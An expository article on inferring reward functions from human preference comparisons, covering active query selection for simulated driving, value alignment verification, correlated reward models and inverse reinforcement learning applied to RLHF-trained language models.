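Guiding a robot arm takes some skill. Demonstrating how an autonomous car should drive is also difficult because people may not want the car to drive as they do. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) mention in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* an earlier study in which people thought they wanted a car that drove like them but preferred a more defensive one. Weights inferred from their own driving would have been wrong for the car. Researchers can instead show a person two short drives in a simulator and ask which is better. These comparisons are easy to answer, but each answer carries at most one bit of information, so the choice of drives matters.

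### What an answer rules out

Let d be the feature totals of drive A minus those of drive B. A person with weights w who never errs picks A if w · d is positive and B if it is negative. The weight vectors with w · d = 0 form a plane through the origin (a line, with only two weights), and the person's answer rules out every weight vector on one side of that plane. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, calls this a half-space constraint. Only the direction of w matters, because doubling every weight changes no answer.

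Suppose the reward has two features, speed and distance from other cars, and a person gives three answers:

1. Two drives keep the same distance, and the person picks the one that is a unit faster. The weight on speed, w₁, must be positive.
2. Two drives are equally fast, and the person picks the one that leaves a unit more room. The weight on distance, w₂, must be positive.
3. One drive is a unit faster and the other leaves a unit more room. The person picks the roomier one, so w₂ is larger than w₁.

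The three answers narrow the possible directions from a full circle to 180°, then 90°, then 45°, but they don't determine how much more the person cares about distance. Weights of (1, 1.1) and (1, 50) both fit. Giving up one unit of distance to gain two units of speed would be worthwhile under the first set of weights but not the second. Asking the same three questions again could not settle which set is right.

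Three answers leave much more undetermined when the reward has seven features, as in Basu and colleagues' simulator: closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance from other cars, speed, being in the right-hand lane, and not reversing. Three comparisons test at most three independent combinations of the seven weights, so at least four remain untested. For example, if both drives in every pair stay in the right-hand lane, the answers give no information about the weight on being in that lane.

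Real people sometimes pick the drive they like less. The Bradley–Terry model, the two-option softmax that Freedman and colleagues used for kidney choices, allows for this:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · d)).

Developers use the same formula to train language models on people's comparisons. An answer now changes how probable each set of weights is, by Bayes' theorem, but rules none out. The table shows how the three answers above affect four candidate weight vectors, with β = 1. All four vectors have the same length, so they imply equally consistent answers.

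| Weights (speed, distance) | Start | After answer 1 | After answer 2 | After answer 3 | If the person never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 25% | 32% | 37% | 20% | Ruled out |
| (1, 2) | 25% | 26% | 37% | 53% | Possible |
| (−1, 2) | 25% | 10% | 13% | 26% | Ruled out |
| (2, −1) | 25% | 32% | 13% | 1% | Ruled out |

Someone with weights of (−1, 2) dislikes speed and would have picked the faster drive only by mistake. The model assigns such a mistake a probability of 27%, so these weights still have a probability of 26% at the end. The calculation also treats each answer as independent. People do reverse their answers, as they did in the kidney dilemmas, but someone who misjudges a drive for a lasting reason will misjudge it again, and the model would count the repeated mistake as new evidence.

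### Choosing the next pair

After the three answers, some questions would add no information. If the person never errs and one drive is a unit faster but two units closer to other cars, all the remaining weights favour the drive that keeps more distance. The most useful pair splits the remaining 45° in half, which here means that one drive is about 2.4 units faster and one unit closer. If every question halved the range, ten answers in all would narrow the direction of the weights to about a third of a degree.

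Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied this idea to driving. Their program constructs new pairs of drives instead of picking them from a list of recorded ones. The drives obey the physics of the car, and each pair is designed so that either answer should remove as much as possible of the remaining volume of weights. They prove a bound on the number of questions needed. In simulation, the method approached the true reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new drives. They then tried it with real people.

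When answers are noisy, "volume removed" means probability removed. In Basu and colleagues' version, the expected amount for a comparison works out to

2p̄(1 − p̄),

where p̄ is the probability of the answer "A", averaged over the current beliefs about the weights. This is largest when p̄ is ½, meaning that the program can't predict the answer. But an answer can be unpredictable for two reasons. The candidate weights may disagree about which drive is better, or they may all imply that the person is indifferent. Two identical drives get the highest possible score, although the answer would be worthless.

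*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses expected information gain instead. This is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the weights. The next table applies both measures to the four candidates after the third answer.

| Next pair | Expected volume removed | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
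| One drive two units faster and one unit closer | 0.498 | 0.38 bits |
| The first pair again | 0.459 | 0.16 bits |
| Two identical drives | 0.500 | 0 bits |

Mindermann and colleagues also explain why comparing two poor options can reveal more than seeing someone's favourite. In their example, Alice is shopping for flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight, so she takes a $7 non-stop daytime flight. This choice doesn't show whether she minds flying overnight. If she has to choose between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight, neither of which she would normally buy, she picks the daytime one, which shows that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight. In their experiments, which simulated all the human answers, asking as few as five small random questions led to better choices in new situations than asking for one choice from the full range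 of rewards.

The most informative questions may be the hardest to answer. According to the formula in the Stanford slides, a comparison gives more information when the drives differ more, and the most when the person is equally likely to pick either. By this measure, the best pair is two very different drives that the person likes about equally. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) therefore aims to choose questions for the user's experience as well as for efficiency.

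Some uncertainty about the weights isn't worth removing because it doesn't affect how the car drives. If no manoeuvre ever offers more than ten units of speed for one unit of distance, the car will drive the same way whether distance matters 20 times as much as speed or 50 times. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites evidence that choosing questions by uncertainty about the weights can be suboptimal for reasons like this. Later methods choose questions by their effect on behaviour or regret, but one of them needs a fast way to find the best policy for any reward, which is often unavailable.

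### Asking which feature mattered

Basu and colleagues obtain more from each pair by adding a second question: which feature was most responsible for your preference? They assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

P(name feature f) = exp(β |w_f d_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β |wᵢ dᵢ|).

(The paper prints the main version of this formula without the absolute value of the weight. The person would then be least likely to name a feature they strongly dislike, such as closeness to the edge of the road. Another formula in the paper uses the absolute value.)

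If the person never errs, naming one of seven features as the main reason gives six more inequalities, because that feature must contribute at least as much as each of the others. In the two-feature example, suppose w₂ is already known to be larger than w₁, and the program shows two drives, one of which is two units faster and leaves one unit more room. Choosing between them is very easy but reveals nothing about the weights, since the same drive is better on both counts. But if the person says that distance was the main reason, w₂ must be at least 2w₁, and if they say speed, it must be at most 2w₁. The program can therefore learn about a trade-off without making the person choose between two drives they like equally.

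When there are only two features and each favors a different drive, the extra question adds no information if the person never errs. Someone who picks the drive with more distance over the faster one has already shown that distance contributed more than speed.

The method also needs features that people can understand and tell apart. If the list leaves out the real reason for a preference, as the robot arm's list left out the laptop, the person has to name something else or skip the question.

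### Simulated drivers and real ones

Basu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose true weights they knew. They used 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions, drawn from a pool of 7,000 pairs of drives. When the answers were error-free, asking about features improved the results on all four measures. The clearest gain was in the probability assigned to the true weights (F(1, 778) = 374.02). The direction of the single best estimate improved much less clearly (F(1, 778) = 4.89, p = 0.02), so the extra answers seem to have raised the probability of the true weights more than they improved the best estimate.

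Basu and colleagues count weights as close to the truth if they are within about 26° of it. If all directions are equally likely at the start, only about 1 in 860 is that close, so narrowing the range to this size would take about ten answers even if every comparison were perfect and halved the possibilities. In one simulation with noisy answers and feature questions, the program assigned these close weights a probability of 0.6 after 40 questions. This rose to 0.8 when simulated users could answer "I don't know" to a feature question, presumably because skipping removed the least reliable answers. Surprisingly, it fell to 0.23 when the program also took the option of skipping into account in choosing its questions. The researchers suspect that the volume measure caused the drop.

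The evidence from real people is much more limited. Ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with feature questions, and the program learned one reward from each set. The students then watched the car drive under both rewards in ten new situations, and 74% of the time they preferred the one learned with feature questions. They also rated that reward's driving significantly higher for matching what they wanted and for balancing safety and efficiency.

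This result supports feature questions, but it doesn't show how accurate the learned weights were, because nobody knew the students' true weights. Both learned rewards could be wrong even if one was better than the other. The two methods also required different amounts of effort, since 20 comparisons with feature questions require up to 40 answers. If answering a feature question takes as long as making a comparison, 40 plain comparisons would have been a fairer baseline.

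In a pilot study with real users, Basu and colleagues estimated people's consistency, β, at 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons accompanied by feature questions. At these levels, a person choosing between two drives that differ by half a unit of reward would pick the better one 69% and 94% of the time, respectively. Thinking about the reasons may have helped people compare, but the program also chose easier pairs when it could ask about features, favouring drives that differed in only a few respects. The researchers used both estimates in their noisy simulations, so some of the advantage of feature questions there may come from more reliable comparisons rather than from the feature answers themselves.

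### A driving test for the car

We can use the same geometry to check a car that already has a reward. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) seek a short "driver's test" that any car with acceptable weights passes and any other car fails. They call a car aligned in a given environment if its policy is optimal under the tester's reward from every state. In the approximate version, the policy may fall short of optimal by up to a small amount ε. A car's weights can therefore differ from the tester's as long as they lead to equally good driving.

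The tester's own reward determines which action is best in each state. For every best action a and every worse action b, the car's weights w′ should satisfy

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0,

where Φ(s, a) is the expected feature counts after taking action a in state s and then driving as the tester would want. The inequality has to be strict, because a car with a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy "at least zero" in every case.

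Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the test can leave them out. Suppose the tester's weights on speed and distance are (1, 2), and that the choices on the test roads require the following of the car:

- w₁ > 0
- w₂ > 0
- w₂ > w₁
- 3w₁ > w₂
- 2w₂ > w₁

The third and fourth inequalities imply the rest, so two questions are enough. The car must prefer a unit of distance to a unit of speed, and three units of speed to a unit of distance. A car with weights of (1, 1.5) passes, and should, because it would drive on these roads exactly as the tester wants. A car with weights of (1, 5) fails because it would give up too much speed for distance.

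Brown and colleagues prove that exact verification is possible if the tester knows their own reward, the car always takes an action that is best under its reward, and the car's reward is a weighted sum of the same features the tester uses. The tester can then ask for the car's weights, its rewards or values in particular states, or its preferences between drives. The answers are evidence of what the car will do only if they come from the same reward that controls its driving.

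The guarantee fails if the tester can only watch what the car does. A car that is indifferent between two actions may happen to take the right one during the test and the wrong one afterwards. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible in this case, and that even high confidence may require watching the car several times in every state. A car with an extra feature can also pass the test and then misbehave. For instance, if it has a weight on overtaking lorries and no lorry appears in the test, its answers would not reveal that weight.

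Passing on one set of roads doesn't guarantee good driving on another either. Suppose a new road offers 1.8 units of speed for one unit of distance. The tester would decline, since 1.8 is less than 2, but the car with weights of (1, 1.5) would accept. Brown and colleagues have a partial remedy. A tester can verify a rational car's alignment across an infinite family of environments by observing its policy in just two, but the tester must design both for the purpose.

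For most people, the hardest condition to meet is knowing their own reward. Someone who can't state their weights must first estimate them from their own comparisons, and the test then checks the car against that estimate. If the person's true weights are (1, 3.5) but the estimate from a few noisy answers is (1, 2), the two-question test would fail a car that drives exactly as the person wants. Brown and colleagues give an approximate method for this situation and try it in a driving simulator, but it lacks the exact test's guarantee.

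### What pooled comparisons hide

So far, all the answers have come from one person. Companies and researchers often pool comparisons from many people, and the earlier kidney studies showed that a pooled 70% could mean either mild agreement or two opposed camps. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit. It treats each person's values for the options as a random draw from a normal distribution in which the values can be correlated, so people who like one fast drive may tend to like another. Pairwise comparisons cannot determine these correlations, however many people answer, but rankings of three options can.

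Suppose people value two fast drives and a cautious one equally on average, with equal variation. In any pair, half the people prefer each drive, whatever the correlations. The table shows how often people rank the cautious drive first, second and last, depending on the correlation between their values for the two fast drives. Their values for the cautious drive are independent of both.

| Correlation between the fast drives | Every pair | Cautious first | Cautious second | Cautious last |
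|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 50–50 | 27% | 47% | 27% |
| 0 | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 50–50 | 43% | 14% | 43% |

When the correlation is high, people divide into those who like fast driving and those who don't, so few rank the cautious drive between the two fast ones. The pairwise results are identical in all three rows. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results would give the three drives equal scores and predict that a third of people would choose the cautious one if offered all three. In the last row, the actual figure is 43%.

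Nadis (2026), in *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, an MIT news article about the result, reports that two-way comparisons alone give no information about correlations. This is strictly true when people value the options equally on average, as in the table. When the averages differ, the split in each pair also depends on how much people's values vary relative to each other, so pairs give some information about correlations, but infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations still fit equally well.

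Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show the difference in simulations where a model predicts a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. With equal averages and strong correlations, a model fitted to pairwise choices was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and one fitted to three-way choices was right 79% of the time. With unequal averages and the same kind of correlations, both were right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for the ordinary softmax model without correlations.

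The improvement on real data was small. In a survey where everyone ranked the same types of sushi, the three-way model predicted 68% of choices and the ordinary softmax model 66%. On film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens, the two models did about equally well. Large differences in average popularity made most choices predictable without correlations.

Correlations matter more for choosing a set of options than for predicting a single choice. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the ordinary model picked the two most popular, both tuna. The three-way model paired tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna. Similarly, a manufacturer offering two driving styles to customers who fall into two camps should offer one style for each camp, even if two versions of the same style have the highest average scores.

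When experts disagree, researchers who pool anonymous comparisons therefore can't tell whether the experts share one view with individual variation or belong to schools that differ on many questions at once. Averaging might be reasonable in the first case, but in the second it could produce a policy that no expert would endorse. Researchers can ask experts to rank three options at a time or, as Nadis explains, combine best-of-three choices with ordinary comparisons. They can also record who gave each answer. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that a method that tracks individuals recovered the correlations nearly as well (78%) in the simulation with equal averages, though it needs many answers from each person. Tracking individuals is probably more practical with a handful of experts, since a few rankings of three from five people wouldn't be enough to estimate the percentages in the table.

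The amount of data needed for a given precision grows roughly with the square of the number of options, which is manageable. But the proven bound also contains the probability of the rarest ranking raised to the power −24. With three options there are six rankings, so this probability is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least about 5 × 10¹⁸. The bound shows how the data requirement grows, but it is too large to use for planning a survey.

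### Imagined drives

Two studies from 2026 reduce the work of collecting feedback in different ways. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) removes the need to simulate the behaviour that people compare. A language model proposes a few features and a likely range for each, and a program draws feature totals at random from these ranges. A person would then compare two lists of numbers, such as 200 infections under a strict lockdown and 900 under a mild one.

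The program draws each feature separately, so features that always occur together in real behaviour can vary independently. To keep the questions simple, the two lists differ in at most two features. If the answers contain no errors, the program computes the smallest and largest values of w · d for each candidate question over all weights that fit the earlier answers. When one value is negative and the other positive, the plane for that question still cuts through the remaining region. Among these questions, the program asks the one with the widest gap between the two values.

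Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated lockdown policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. They scored the learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one test, a language model made the comparisons from a realistic description of the goals. When the goal for insulin dosing was to put health first, the learned reward scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description. For one of the two traffic goals, however, the method did worse than having a language model write the reward function.

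In another test, the researchers used the true reward to generate either 1,000 error-free answers or 2,000 noisy ones. The true reward could not be applied directly to imagined trajectories, so they fitted a translation of it to the true ranking of 500 trajectories. They used the same 500 trajectories for the test, so the results may be too favourable.

No person answered any of the comparisons, and the researchers leave open whether people can judge trajectories that may be physically impossible. A thousand questions would also be far too many for a busy expert. The method reduces the need for simulation and risky trials, but it would have to work with far fewer answers to be useful when human answers are scarce.

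### Choosing the road

Demonstrations can also be more informative if researchers choose where they take place. Road conditions are easy to change in a driving simulator, but every demonstration takes a skilled person's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that chooses which environment to show the expert next, aiming to learn a reward that works in all of them.

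Each environment reveals only some combinations of the weights. An empty road, for example, gives no information about how much distance a driver wants to keep from other cars. The method first uses every available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the best policy depends most on combinations of weights that are still poorly known.

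After the first phase, doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the proven limit on regret. The limit holds for the worst of the available environments, and having more environments to choose from lengthens only the first phase. For an environment outside the set, the limit has an extra term for combinations of weights that none of the available environments could reveal. For example, if all the available roads are empty, the car can't learn how to behave in traffic from any number of demonstrations.

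In a test with 100 random mazes, actively choosing the mazes worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The version that achieved this left out the first phase, and the guarantee does not apply to it. The full method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When a simulated expert wanders evenly around such a maze, its path shows that the ordinary squares are all equally rewarding. The advantage of active choice depends on how the environments differ. In another test, it reduced the worst regret in unseen environments by about a third when some training environments were much more distinctive than others, but by less than a tenth when all were about equally different.

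These simulated experts followed the assumed choice model exactly. For experts who do not, the researchers prove that the guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. If an expert's mistakes lose twice as much reward, this additional error can be twice as large, and more demonstrations do not remove it. The drivers in Basu and colleagues' earlier study were mistaken experts in this sense, because they drove less defensively than the car they would like to ride in. Better roads would not have corrected what the car learned from their driving, but the drivers could still have said which of two drives they preferred.

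## Language models whose training reward is known

Developers train language models on comparisons much like those between simulated drives. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the procedure, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the replies people preferred. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to write replies that score highly.

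Fitting the reward model is a one-step inverse problem, with the prompt as the state and the complete reply as the action. As with the clinical judges, potential-based shaping cannot arise, but adding an amount that depends only on the prompt still leaves comparisons between replies to that prompt unchanged. The fitted reward may also reflect preferences that no annotator expressed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma language models. The two groups of reward models differ in how they score words about personal agency and words about relationships, and the underlying language models already differed in the same way.

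Researchers can also infer a reward from a trained language model's replies and compare it with the reward model used to train it. This check isn't possible with clinicians or taxi drivers, because their true rewards are unknown.

### Why training leaves a trace of the reward

Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the best policy under this objective:

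π_E(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ and π_E are the probabilities of reply y to prompt x before and after training, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is the strength of the penalty. A high β means a weak response to the reward, the reverse of its role in the earlier formulas. If training doubles the probability of a polite reply and halves that of a rude one, their rewards differ by β(ln 2 − ln ½) ≈ 1.4β. Softmax choice follows from the training objective here, provided that training comes close to the best policy, whereas with human experts it is an assumption.

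Beigi and colleagues mix one reply from the trained model with four from the original model and train a network to pick out the trained model's reply. The network's scores are the inferred reward. They tested this on Llama-2-7B, using five known reward models in turn. The rank correlation between inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. The correlation rose with more data, from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000.

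They then trained the original model again, this time on the inferred reward. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred this model to the one trained on the true reward in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. A method that copied the trained model's preferences without inferring a separate reward did slightly better, but researchers can inspect an inferred reward.

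### Recovering a toxicity reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, had earlier tried to recover a reward from two much smaller models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The true reward was the score of a toxicity classifier with its sign reversed. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of the numbers with which the original language model represents a text:

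R̂(o) = w · h(o) + b

The algorithm keeps the representation h fixed and learns only w and b. It uses the maximum-margin method, treating non-toxic texts as the expert's choices and toxic texts as the alternatives. For each pair, let x be the non-toxic text's score minus the toxic text's. The loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative, so the algorithm penalises a wrong ranking twice as heavily as it rewards a right one. (The main experiments used larger penalties.) Training ran for up to 60 rounds, each using 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic texts.

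The paper reports that the inferred rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, but its error analysis implies lower figures, about 75% and 85%. These figures all measure agreement with people's labels, but the purpose was to recover the classifier's reward. The larger model's inferred reward agreed with the classifier's on 72% of the 500 test sentences. This seems poor, because a reward that called every sentence non-toxic agreed on 64%.

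The 72% is somewhat misleading because it depends on each reward's threshold for classifying a sentence as toxic. The published error rates imply that the inferred reward classified 303 sentences as toxic and the true reward 179. Only about eight of the 140 disagreements were sentences that the true reward alone classified as toxic, so the inferred reward mostly had a stricter threshold. Adding a constant to a reward changes no comparison, so the data could not have determined the threshold. A rank correlation would have been a better test.

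It is also unclear how much of the success came from the trained models' behaviour. The training details mention a pool of 1,500 sentences with human toxicity labels and describe the demonstrations as perfect. If these sentences were used in place of the models' own outputs, the algorithm learned toxicity from people's labels rather than from a trained model's behaviour.

Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the language models with the inferred rewards. The table shows how often the resulting models produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

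| Model | Before training | True reward | Good inferred reward | Poor inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the good inferred reward worked as well as the true one. The larger model provides little evidence, because even the true reward lowered its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, not much more than the variation between runs. The poor inferred rewards came from language models whose first round of training had hardly changed their outputs. In the formula above, a model that has not changed implies the same reward for every reply to a prompt. So even when a model's training reward is known, the model may not have learned to pursue it.

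The inferred reward also changed from round to round. Eight versions for the smaller model classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. These differences show how much the data left undetermined about the reward. Joselowitz and colleagues consider them a strength because the versions could represent different human preferences, but that is hard to accept here because a single classifier supplied the training reward.

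*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, addressed this ambiguity with a Bayesian version that divides the pairs into five batches and uses the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next. A model trained on the average reward after the first batch avoided toxic words by writing repetitive, broken-off text. Models trained on the averages after later batches did not do this, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

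Larger models made toxicity easier to recover. The average gap between toxic and non-toxic texts grew from 1.3 standard deviations with a 1-billion-parameter model to 1.8 with an 8-billion-parameter model. For helpfulness, which is less clear-cut, accuracy on pairs rose only from 72.5% to 72.9%.

Bou and colleagues also report that five successive updates gave a much narrower posterior than a single update, with similar accuracy. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in batches, so if both used the same pairs, the extra certainty would come from the approximation rather than from more information.

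### Learning from near ties

Most pairs in these experiments are easy. Almost any sensible reward ranks a polite sentence above a string of insults, so such pairs rule out few candidates. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, therefore concentrate on "failures", the pairs that the current inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method, failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, minimises

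L = L_base + λ L_fail + (λ/2) ‖w_F‖².

L_base covers all pairs. In the maximum-margin version, the loss for a pair is max(0, M − Δ), where Δ is the preferred text's reward minus the other's and M is the required margin. L_fail uses the same formula for the failures, but with a larger margin. The corrections come from a separate set of weights, w_F, which is added to the main weights, and the last term keeps w_F small. The maximum-entropy version uses a steeper softmax for the failures instead of a larger margin.

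Suppose the margin is 0.8, the larger margin is 1 and λ is 10. A pair with Δ = 2 receives no penalty. A near tie with Δ = 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.5 under the ordinary rule and another 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7 because it counts as a failure, so it dominates the fitting. As training goes on, the algorithm lowers λ and counts fewer pairs as failures. It can identify failures from Δ alone or, when toxicity labels exist, from both Δ and the labels.

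Patel and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 pairs from each of several small language models. The table gives results for the model with 410 million parameters. The second column is the probability that a non-toxic text gets a higher reward than a toxic one. The third is the distance from the true reward, ignoring differences in scale or an added constant, so lower is better.

| Method | Correct ranking | Distance from true reward |
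|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found without labels | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The last method ranked texts best, but its reward was further from the true one than either baseline's. (The paper's text wrongly gives the version without labels the smallest distance.) On 10,000 comments written by people, this method was right where the ordinary maximum-entropy method was wrong 1,001 times, and the reverse happened 457 times. A researcher who didn't know the true reward would have taken these results as evidence that this method's reward was closer to it. The versions whose rewards were actually closer needed toxicity labels, which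 would be unavailable if nobody knew what the model had been trained to do.

Training on a failure-aware reward also worked better than training on an ordinary inferred reward. The resulting model produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained on the ordinary inferred reward and 4% for one trained on the true reward.

Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter margins leave a smaller set of acceptable weights, and conclude that the reward becomes less ambiguous. In the maximum-margin version, however, the smaller set allows all the same rankings. If the margin for failures rises from 1 to 2, any weights that were acceptable before will meet the new margin once they are doubled, and doubling changes no ranking. The stricter margin can rule out rankings only if the size of the weights is also limited. With that limit, requiring a wide gap excludes the true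 reward if the classifier scores the two texts in a difficult pair almost equally.

The method also assumes that the trained model's text is always the better of the pair, but a trained model sometimes writes the more toxic continuation by chance. If the inferred reward ranks such a pair correctly, the algorithm counts the ranking as an error and adjusts the reward to reverse it. Pairs in which both texts are harmless provide little information about toxicity. When most pairs were harmless, the method did no better than the baselines and sometimes slightly worse.

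### Preferences written as principles

Even an accurate reward model contains too many numbers for anyone to read. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, express preferences as a short list of written principles, called a constitution, such as "select the more polite output". Their algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model sees pairs of texts with the annotators' choices and proposes principles that could explain each choice.
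2. The program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs and votes for the first text, the second or neither.
5. The program discards principles that rarely apply or do not help, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

The researchers test the constitution by having a language model use it to judge pairs, then counting how often the model's choices match the annotators'. They first generated choices from principles they had written themselves, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream. The algorithm often found principles close to these, which corresponds to recovering a known reward.

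Human choices are a harder test because the judge has preferences of its own. On AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons, the language model GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about as often without a constitution as with one, so its agreement was not evidence that the principles captured their preferences. Findeis and colleagues then reversed all the annotators' choices. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices on its own, but with 66% when it followed a constitution derived from 65 other pairs, so in this case the principles must have carried information about the choices.

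Several constitutions can reconstruct the same choices, partly because qualities of a text occur together, as clarity and originality did in the editor's manuscripts. Longer replies, for example, may also be more complete. Findeis and colleagues found that a principle favouring overly long replies matched 57% of the choices to which it applied in one large dataset, but they stress that annotators need not have followed it. Reconstruction is also far from perfect, so two constitutions that each reproduce 66% of the choices could contradict each other on as many as 68% of the pairs.

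In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) report that two language models each derived a constitution from PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people from diverse backgrounds. One constitution emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while the other favoured inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice. The two constitutions reconstructed 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices, respectively.

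A list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them. If one reply is more accurate and the other is shorter, a constitution that favours both accuracy and brevity doesn't determine which to choose. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model's judgments under a constitution with a simple majority vote of its principles, and the two agreed only 73% of the time. Rewriting vague principles and removing weak ones raised this to 78%. Models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two different language models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which text it favoured 72% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model was asked twice. A language model that reconstructs choices well may therefore be supplying a weighting of the principles that the constitution lacks.

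### From trained models to people

A method that fails on a trained language model is unlikely to work on a human expert, but success on a model is much weaker evidence that the method will work on an expert. The model was trained to maximise the reward the researchers are trying to recover, under a penalty that produces softmax choice. Nobody trained Harries's doctors to maximise a fixed formula, and their choices may come from habits, rules or several conflicting aims.

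Researchers also have the language model from before it was trained on the reward, so they can attribute the change in its behaviour to the reward. They have no such baseline for a doctor's priorities. They can also collect 50,000 pairs of replies from a language model, whereas a busy expert may answer 20 questions. A toxicity classifier and a language model both learn from large amounts of text, so the language model's representation is likely to contain much of what the classifier responds to. Intensive-care records may omit much of what a doctor responds to.

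In a closer test, researchers would pay people according to a formula, let them learn by experience which choices pay well, and then try to infer the formula from their choices. The researchers would know the true reward, and the choices would include human errors and shortcuts. The test would show whether the method can cope with the way people choose, though only for a goal that the researchers had supplied.

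## An expert whose way of choosing is unknown

Most of the methods described so far use a softmax model of choice, in which people's errors are random. But people also make systematic errors, such as putting things off, misjudging risks and planning only a few steps ahead. An algorithm that doesn't account for these errors will attribute them to people's preferences.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

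Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how a person chooses. They describe the person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. To simplify the problem, they assume the observer knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every state, but sees neither the reward function nor the planner.

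Imagine an office worker who always takes the lift and never the stairs. At least four pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for the lift | Reward for the stairs | The worker, on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 1 | 0 | Prefers the lift |
| Takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | Dislikes the lift and does the opposite of what they want |
| Takes the lift whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Wants nothing |
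| Takes whatever is easier at the moment | 0 | 1 | Would rather have the exercise but gives in |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the first three rows degenerate, because one can write them down for any behaviour without learning anything about the person. Applied to a whole life, the method that gives the sensible-sounding "prefers the lift" implies that people want everything they do, including missing a train because they misread the timetable.

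Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Observation therefore can't rule out any reward. Watching the person in a second environment can resolve the shaping ambiguity, but it doesn't help here, because such a planner can produce the behaviour in the new environment too.

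This also limits how well anyone could act on the worker's behalf. Suppose a building manager has to close either the lift or the stairs, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to the worker. The largest possible regret is 2, from keeping the option worth −1 and closing the one worth 1. Since every reward fits the worker's behaviour, either decision could have this regret. Tossing a coin lowers the worst expected regret to 1, and no other rule does better. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally in 2017 that, whatever policy a helper follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest possible. This is a worst case over all rewards, including implausible ones. It shows that behaviour alone can't rule out a large loss, but not that one is likely.

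### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

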